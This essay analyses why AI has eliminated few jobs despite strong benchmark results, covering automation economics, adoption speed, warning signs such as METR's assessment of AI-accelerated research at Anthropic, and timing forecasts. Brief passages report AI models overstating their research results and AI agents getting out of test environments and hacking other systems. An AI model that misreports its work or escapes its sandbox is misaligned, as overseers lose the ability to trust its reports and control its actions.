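Human hours decline gradually until the machine is 97% accurate, then drop to zero over the next percentage point. The $50 figure is arbitrary, as andreinfante admits, but a higher one only delays the drop, to about 99.8% accuracy at $500 per mistake. Real sentences vary in difficulty and real mistakes vary in cost, so an actual firm would cut its translators more gradually. Even so, if unreliability is the main obstacle, small job losses today are weak evidence that later ones will be small. The losses should begin in work where mistakes are cheap or easy to spot.

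### The parts of a job that remain

If AI cuts the time needed for a share s of a job to nothing, and the rest takes as long as before, output per worker rises to at most

1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Automating half of a job can at most double output, and automating 90% can at most multiply it by ten. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

Software is the best place to test explanations of the gap, because AI is strongest there and regulation is light. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, which includes testing the product and being accountable for it. They argue that AI has shortened only the building stage. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30%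 more releases.

The formula fits these figures well. If writing code made up 26% of the work behind a release and became eight times as fast, releases would rise by about 30%. Studies have found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so 26% is plausible. Even instantaneous coding would raise the gain only to 35%.

But lines of code overstate the speed-up. In logs from developers who volunteered to share them, 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the finished work. If the same is true on GitHub, the useful speed-up would be about 3.5 times and the ceiling on the gain would be 48%. With or without this adjustment, most of the benefit from faster coding has already arrived.

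Economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993) explains why the remaining tasks can also become more valuable. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. A worker who does ten tasks at 90% quality produces 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the maximum value. If a machine does nine of them perfectly, the total rises to 90%. Improving the last task from 90% to 95% then adds 2.6 times as much value as before, so an employer has more reason to pay for someone good at it. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have extended the theory to AI and found that partial automation can raise workers' incomes for this reason.

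Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, the tasks that people still do are weak links that limit total output, however fast machines improve at everything else. They estimate that automation will accelerate growth, but that output in 2040 will be only about 4% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

The obvious objection is that AI may later automate the remaining tasks too. Output per worker can at most double when the share of work automated is 50%, but it can rise a hundredfold when the share is 99%. In *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that a model that writes 90% of the code doesn't replace 90% of engineers. But he expected models to eventually do all of today's engineering tasks, and demand for engineers to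 eventually fall by 90%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will move on to harder decisions, because a decision that anyone can delegate to AI no longer gives a firm an advantage. That has happened with software so far, but nothing guarantees that people will be better than AI at the harder decisions. Their argument about accountability is stronger, because laws can require a responsible human however good the machine is. They also compare the future engineer to a crane operator. This comparison is better support for the claim that the occupation will survive than for the claim that its jobs will, since one crane operator lifts what once took many labourers.

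If the parts of jobs that AI can't do protect workers, occupations that consist mainly of carrying out other people's decisions should shrink first. US statistics already show this pattern in software jobs. They list programmers, who mostly turn specifications into code, separately from software engineers. Programmer employment has been shrinking for years, and programmers earn much less than software engineers.

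### What customers do when prices fall

A firm that needs half as much labour for each product will not necessarily halve its staff, because it may sell more. The Carnegie Endowment identifies two questions that divide people in the debate over AI and jobs: how soon AI will do many tasks reliably, and how strong job creation will be.

The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles sales. If AI removes a share s of the labour in each unit, and the price falls in proportion, employment changes by a factor of

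(1 − s) × (1 / (1 − s))^ε

The first part is the labour needed for each unit, and the second is the growth in sales. The table shows what happens when AI removes half of the labour.

| Elasticity | Sales, relative to before | Employment, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Employment has fallen in some automated industries and grown in others. Farm employment collapsed because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold and the number of programmers has grown with it, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. The economist James Bessen found that automation can first add jobs in an industry and later cut them. In the nineteenth century, machines removed about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers increased because the cheaper cloth sold so well. Once people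 had enough cloth, further automation cut jobs.

The formula gives an optimistic estimate of employment because it treats the price as falling in proportion to labour. If wages are only half of a firm's costs, halving the labour needed per unit cuts the price by just 25%. An elasticity of 1.5 then raises sales by 54%, and employment falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%. Keeping employment level would take an elasticity of about 2.4. Firms may also keep some of the savings as profit, in which case prices would fall by less.

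Evidence from software does not yet clearly support the optimistic case. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If demand were elastic enough and prices had already fallen, employment should have grown faster than it would have without AI. The research excludes self-employed engineers, so the true slowdown may be smaller. The extra demand may also take longer to appear than the savings in labour.

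Rising demand does little to protect jobs in customer service, where the evidence of displacement is strongest, because few people will ask for more refunds just because they are cheaper to process. It also protects workers only while each unit of output still needs some human labour. In andreinfante's example, the firm might hire more translators as books became cheaper to translate, then dismiss them all once the machine's work no longer needed checking.

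### Slow adoption

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half in 1919. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the building around the flow of work, which often required a new factory. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* argues that technologies with many uses usually spread slowly because firms have to redesign themselves to get the full benefit.

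Reorganising work around a useful new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to reorganise the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. Once they finish and return to production, output rises to 120. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. They estimated that the level of US productivity in 2017 would have been about 16% higher if the hidden investment that went with computers and software had been counted.

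During the dip, a firm needs at least as many people as before, which would help explain why employment has held up. But a dip looks the same whether or not a large gain follows. The economist Michael Spence, writing for interest.co.nz, says AI has not reached the upswing, so nobody can tell how large it will be. He expects a flatter curve if sectors that employ many people, such as health care and construction, continue to lag.

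Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Faster invention speeds up only the first stage.

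Second Thoughts quotes some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The quoted productivity estimates imply that it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, which would have raised labour productivity by at most about 0.9% (0.035 × 0.25). Poor results outside the laboratory further delay adoption in safety-critical work. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that making a product available doesn't mean people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

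Regulation could delay the effects much longer. *Heretical thoughts on AI*, by the economist Eli Dourado, asked whether AI might change everything except the economy. He noted that in the United States the smartphone era had been the worst period for productivity growth in a century. In his view, land-use rules hold back housing, and regulation holds back energy and transport, so better software would do little for any of them. The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry, according to Verinia's (2023) summary of the essay.

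Coey (2025) uses an economy that produces only houses and code to illustrate how a stagnant industry holds back the others. Suppose half of the workers are in each industry, people want houses and code in equal amounts, and only coding becomes more productive. If coders become nine times as productive, the economy needs just 10% of its workers for code. The rest build houses, and output of both goods rises by 80%. Output can never more than double, which is also the limit for a job that is half automated. Nobody in this economy is unemployed for long, so AI could eliminate most coding jobs without much effect on total employment. Coey warns against treating such limits as proof that AI matters little, because abundance in the productive industries could still make people much richer.

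One reply to Dourado is that the unregulated part of the economy may be enough to speed up overall growth. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary of his essay, calculates that semiconductors alone could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040 if the industry grew by 30% a year.

There is also good reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did. An article in the IMF (2025) magazine *Finance & Development* found that computing raised productivity far faster than steam had, which suggests that societies have become better at using new technologies. AI also runs on computers that firms already own. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Managers are not generally reluctant to cut staff, either. In a survey of more than 1,000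 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. AI's 2026 results in mathematics are therefore not evidence against their view, though fast adoption would be. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that slow adoption so far doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble older technologies, because a technology unlike any before it could also start gradually.

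### Abilities that are still missing

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects slow adoption as an explanation for the gap, calling it "cope" that excuses what models can't do. He borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison to skilled, experienced immigrants, who fit into an economy right away without waiting decades for firms to redesign themselves around them. Patel argues that an AI with the same abilities should fit in even faster, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes, and a firm could copy a model it had already tested instead of risking a new hire. Companies hire people all the time despite the trouble and risk, so if AI could do what those people do, companies would already spend trillions of dollars a year on it. Because they don't, Patel concludes that AI must lack something important.

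Patel thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why people are valuable, which is that the biologist's laboratory doesn't have to build a training programme for each small task, then another when it changes how it prepares slides.

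A simple calculation shows how much difference such learning can make. Suppose a new video editor and a model both choose clips well 70% of the time, so a benchmark on the first day would find no difference between them. The editor then reduces her error rate by a fifth each month, while the model stays the same. After six months she chooses well 92% of the time. Her chance of choosing ten good clips in a row has risen from 3% to 44%, while the model's is still 3%.

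Much of what an employee learns is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. METR's comparison of outside contractors with regular maintainers suggests how much time such knowledge can save. Physical work is another gap, since robots can compete with people on cost for only a tiny share of tasks. Patel attributes this to poor learning too. People can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely after very little practice, so the machinery is already good enough.

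Amodei replies that adoption is slow, though much faster than for earlier technologies. Any developer can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quickly, but start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do. A large company has to get approval from its lawyers, pass security and compliance checks, justify the cost and roll the product out to perhaps 3,000 developers. These delays don't depend on what the model can do. The comparison with immigrants also overlooks some obstacles, because firms already have contracts, supervisors and insurance designed for human employees. Even with these in place, immigrant doctors may wait years for a licence.

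Amodei doubts that learning on the job is essential. A model can read a million words of background at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and he thinks this ability and broad training may be enough for models to earn trillions of dollars. He says Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code. Patel answers that programming is unusual, because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know.

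They disagree less about the present than about the future. Amodei told Patel that he didn't believe AI was "basically at AGI", and that everyone in Washington would know if it were. He expected a delay of one or two years, or at most five, between AI that matches Nobel laureates and trillions of dollars in revenue. That is closer to Patel's view than to Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades". In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He also estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

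Patel's evidence from revenue is weaker than his comparison with new employees. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion, Anthropic's 2025 revenue alone was about 1/2,000 of that, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. Revenue also understates the work AI does, because competition can push the price of a task far below what a person would charge for it.

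Patel also points out that the best office workers produce a disproportionate share of the value. Comparing a model with the average employee therefore overstates the model's worth. By the same reasoning, its impact could grow very quickly once it matches the best workers.

### Telling slow adoption from missing abilities

The most direct way to test whether missing abilities or slow adoption explains the gap is to find an employer that wants to automate its work and faces few obstacles. Epoch AI came close to being such an employer when it tried to automate its own office tasks, and the models fell short. This suggests that missing abilities are a cause, although the evidence comes from one small organisation. Large companies start using the same product long after start-ups do, which suggests that slow adoption is also a cause. Both probably contribute, but slow adoption can't explain why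 willing users still have to correct or redo so much of what AI produces. The observations below would help to show which matters more.

| Observation | Expected if slow adoption is the main cause | Expected if missing abilities are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI models stop improving for several years | Job losses keep growing as firms reorganise | Job losses level off well before most office jobs disappear |
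| Willing employers with few legal obstacles try to hand over whole jobs | Most succeed | Most fail, or keep people to correct the work |
| New firms built around AI compete with established ones | New firms need far fewer people for the same output | New firms soon hire people for much the same jobs |
| Developers release a model that learns on the job as well as a person | Adoption speeds up only slightly | Adoption speeds up sharply within a year or two |
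| The same kind of work exists under strict and light regulation | Automation goes much further where regulation is light | Automation stalls at a similar point in both |
| AI takes over most of an occupation's tasks | The people who stay are mainly those whose approval the law or a contract requires | The people who stay are mainly those who know the particular firm, its customers or its equipment |

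## Which warning signs came before job losses

In the 2010s, people expected machines to spend decades taking jobs before any of them became dangerous. This order was reassuring because it implied that mass unemployment would alert society in time. Millions of people would have a personal reason to care about AI, and voters would press governments to control it.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a related argument in 2020. He proposed treating achievements such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors as canaries in a coal mine, and he expected ample time between them and human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post criticising his argument, points out that anyone who expects a shorter interval should start worrying much sooner. Kokotajlo and Karnofsky also doubted that economic upheaval would come first.

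### The argument that no alarm would come

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, went further and argued that no event would serve as an agreed alarm. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, groups of three 38%, and students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke 10%.

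Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hold back from leaving because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, but people leave when the bell rings because everyone knows that leaving is now acceptable.

Yudkowsky thought AI would have no such warning signal. He argued that experts could not provide one, because even inventors misjudge how close they are to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. The *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted his conclusion that people who wait for certainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

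Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed that embarrassment keeps people quiet, but argued that they often act on a danger without any alarm, as evidence accumulates, respected people speak up, and worrying gradually becomes normal. Her reply is compatible with Yudkowsky's narrower claim that no single event will convince everyone.

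### Signs that appeared while unemployment was ordinary

| Date | Sign |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it cannot rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons |
| August 2026 | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two |
| September 2026 | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons |
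| October 2026 | Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts in a test of AI research |
| November 5, 2026 | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |

All but the first of these signs appeared in the year to November 2026, when US unemployment fell.

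### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Given unusual access to Anthropic, METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

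The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress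 had not changed.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, algorithms must improve x times as fast, where

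½x + ½ = 2

so x = 3. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Her figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match does little to confirm it. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

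Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research computing to match, progress doubles. Without the extra computing, progress would rise by only about 46%, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but research computing is a separate input. The cause affects how long the faster progress can last, because a company cannot keep multiplying its computing budget.

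### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. In a securities filing the next day, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statements can both be true because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model.

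Expectations should count as warning signs because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. In October, Anthropic warned in a filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

The August risk report shows how hard the judgment is even with full information. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers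 involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

This supports Yudkowsky's argument. Anthropic had defined the warning sign in advance and METR's staff had seen the confidential data, yet they still could not say for certain whether the sign had appeared.

### Efficient experiments but few new ideas

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested one part of research skill, the ability to choose experiments. A model receives a fixed problem, designs an experiment, studies the result and then designs another. The same coding agent does the programming for every model. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as twice as good as the expert at choosing experiments.

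On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their best scores have kept improving at about the old rate.

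*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent something as good as a recent training method they had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results.

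Epoch compared the models with only one human invention, but a larger study found a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Shanshan Zhong and colleagues, compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work fairly well but fell far short on concrete approaches. The scoring is somewhat unfair to the models, because a good idea that no human published would count as a miss.

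These failures are consistent with METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the ideas. But the failures suggest that AI has accelerated research without taking it over. Anthropic makes the same distinction in *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own progress. The company says it has not built AI that designs its own successor without human help, but that such AI could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

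### Biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

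A company may treat a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule that out, as Anthropic did in 2025. Such a decision does not show that the model is dangerous.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. It also reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations.

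### Does the gap between tests and effects also apply to harm?

A sceptic can accept everything on this list and still doubt that danger is close. AI has done much better on tests than in most jobs, and making a biological weapon is an unusually difficult job. Each of its many steps must work. Much of the necessary skill is physical, and laboratories rarely write all of it down. If these obstacles prevent AI from replacing a laboratory technician, they should also make it hard for AI to guide a novice through the same work.

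The best direct test supports the sceptic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory, similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core set of tasks, so AI made no significant difference.

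With so few successes, a trial of this size would have failed to detect a doubling of the completion rate about 70% of the time. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which had far shorter time horizons on METR's software tasks than current models. Neither the trial nor the difference in time horizons establishes whether newer models are better at guiding laboratory work.

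Anthropic first added its safeguards about the time these models came out. If the trial's result is right, the company acted before its models gave novices much practical help. A useful warning sign should come early, so the result is partly reassuring about the thresholds as well as the models.

The comparison with jobs also breaks down where failure is cheap. An employer needs an agent to succeed nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

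1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would be useless for processing refunds, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The chance to retry matters most in hacking, where software can make many attempts quickly, and much less in biology, where each attempt takes weeks of work and scarce materials.

AI research is different because the company that builds a model can use it immediately, without persuading customers or waiting for licences, so slow adoption provides little protection. But as Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so a benchmark index that rises twice as fast does not necessarily mean that models are becoming useful for real work twice as fast.

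The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for biological weapons and weakest for hacking and AI research.

### Concern rose, but little binding action followed

Public concern about AI rose without mass job losses. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. US unemployment was below 4% at the time.

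By late 2026, concern about AI was widespread. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that 8% thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Grace was right that people can become worried without an alarm. The prospect of unemployment may still have contributed, because people can fear losing their jobs long before they lose them. Answers to a general question about the pace of AI could reflect either that fear or fear of catastrophe, whereas Quinnipiac's question about survival separates the two.

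Officials changed their language too. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

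On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, and in early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

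Binding action has been much rarer. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but he gave no details. China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation. The European Union can restrict the sale of general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover, but it passed the law granting these powers in 2024, before any of the signs in the table.

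Companies have not filled the gap. Brinsa reports that Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 two months later. Anthropic's safety policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them alone.

Yudkowsky's pessimism about whether warning signs would lead to action has held up better than Grace's optimism, although most of the signs are only a few months old and laws usually take years. It is also unclear whether mass unemployment would have prompted more action. Industrial robots eliminated hundreds of thousands of American jobs, and the United States did not restrict the robots. Higher unemployment would also create pressure for income support and job protection, which do little to make AI safer.

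### What each indicator can detect

Employment figures can show that many firms are replacing people with machines, but they are nearly useless for detecting the automation of AI research, because so few people do it. If AI replaced 17,000 researchers at once and none of them found other work, the US unemployment rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points, which is too small a change for the monthly survey to detect.

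Economic output rises with some uses of AI that don't eliminate jobs, such as faster drug development or cheaper software. But it also rises when companies build data centres, regardless of how capable their AI is. A model that a company uses only for its own research adds little to output until the research leads to something for sale.

Capability tests can give warning of specific dangers before anyone is harmed. They show what a model does under test conditions, so they can overstate its usefulness to a novice or understate what a skilled attacker could do with it. They also become less informative as models improve. Understanding AI pointed out that after Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

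Measures of research speed track whether AI is accelerating its own development, the change that worries many forecasters most. They require a baseline from before AI contributed much, and they show acceleration only after it has begun. Outsiders also depend on companies for the data. METR's assessment, for example, covers one company, which decided what the public could see.

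## What the order of events implies for forecasts of timing

Employment figures can't show whether AI research is being automated, but some people still use them to guess when powerful AI will arrive. They reason that AI must still be weak because it has eliminated so few jobs, and that powerful AI is therefore far off. Others conclude from the same record that, because AI became capable before it eliminated many jobs, the losses will be sudden when they come.

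### Why few job losses reveal little about dates

The first inference is partly right. If AI could do most office jobs and firms adopted it quickly, unemployment would be much higher by now. But we would expect few job losses either if firms adopt AI slowly or if AI still lacks abilities that most jobs need.

A Bayesian calculation with illustrative numbers shows the problem. The forecaster multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing such small job losses if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

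| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such small job losses | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office jobs, and firms adopt it quickly | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| AI can do most office jobs, but firms adopt it slowly | 40% | 90% | 48% |
| AI lacks abilities that most office jobs need | 40% | 95% | 51% |

The employment figures make quick adoption very unlikely but barely help distinguish between the other two explanations, which imply different dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AI that can do nearly every office job an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if today's AI can already do most of them, and a 30% chance if today's AI lacks important abilities. The forecaster's overall estimate falls from 60% to 55% after seeing the employment figures.

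Suppose a willing employer with few legal obstacles tries to hand its work to AI and fails. If failure is 30% likely when AI can do most office jobs and 90% likely when it lacks important abilities, the probability that it lacks them rises to 76%, and the chance of AI that can do nearly every office job by 2030 falls to 42%. This one trial changes the forecast more than twice as much as the national employment figures did. Epoch's attempt to automate its own office was roughly such a trial, but it was too small to deserve as much weight as the trial in this example.

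Missing abilities don't guarantee a late date either. Patel (2026) still holds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models' poor learning limits their usefulness at work, but expects superintelligence by 2030. These beliefs are compatible if AI can do enough AI research to help remove its own limitations.

### Whether the upheaval will be sudden

The same two explanations imply different speeds of job loss. If slow adoption is the obstacle, losses should accumulate over years as firms reorganise, even though AI can already do the work. If AI still lacks a necessary ability, a single advance, such as a model that learns on the job, could make many occupations automatable at about the same time. Someone who thinks AI can already do most office work therefore needs a separate reason to expect sudden losses.

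The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that AI companies will put their best people on skills that speed up AI research. For a year or two, public models would then be worse at other work than they could be, and automation would reach teachers and fiction writers more abruptly than researchers. The argument depends on companies neglecting paying customers, which is plausible only while faster research seems worth more than the lost sales.

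Economic models that emphasise bottlenecks instead predict slow change. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, growth accelerates for 75 years, but so slowly that output in 2060 is only 19% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. They calibrated the model on past automation, so it is a better guide to a future in which people still do some tasks than to one in which they do none.

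### Davidson's model of the gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority.

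World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought a starting point of 5% would be too low, because a single success such as driving could account for it, and 50% too high, because AI would already be transforming the economy by then.

He measured the distance between the two points in effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips.

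Davidson's best guess was that full ability would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He had little evidence to go on. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggested a factor of about 100.

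If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the time needed is

years = log₁₀(gap) / log₁₀(g)

A gap of 10,000 is four factors of ten, so tenfold growth a year closes it in four years.

| Size of the gap | Growth of 3.2 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
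| 100 million | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Davidson expected growth of about 3.2 times a year from human effort and investment alone, which gives eight years. His full model adds feedback, in which AI that takes over research tasks speeds up further progress.

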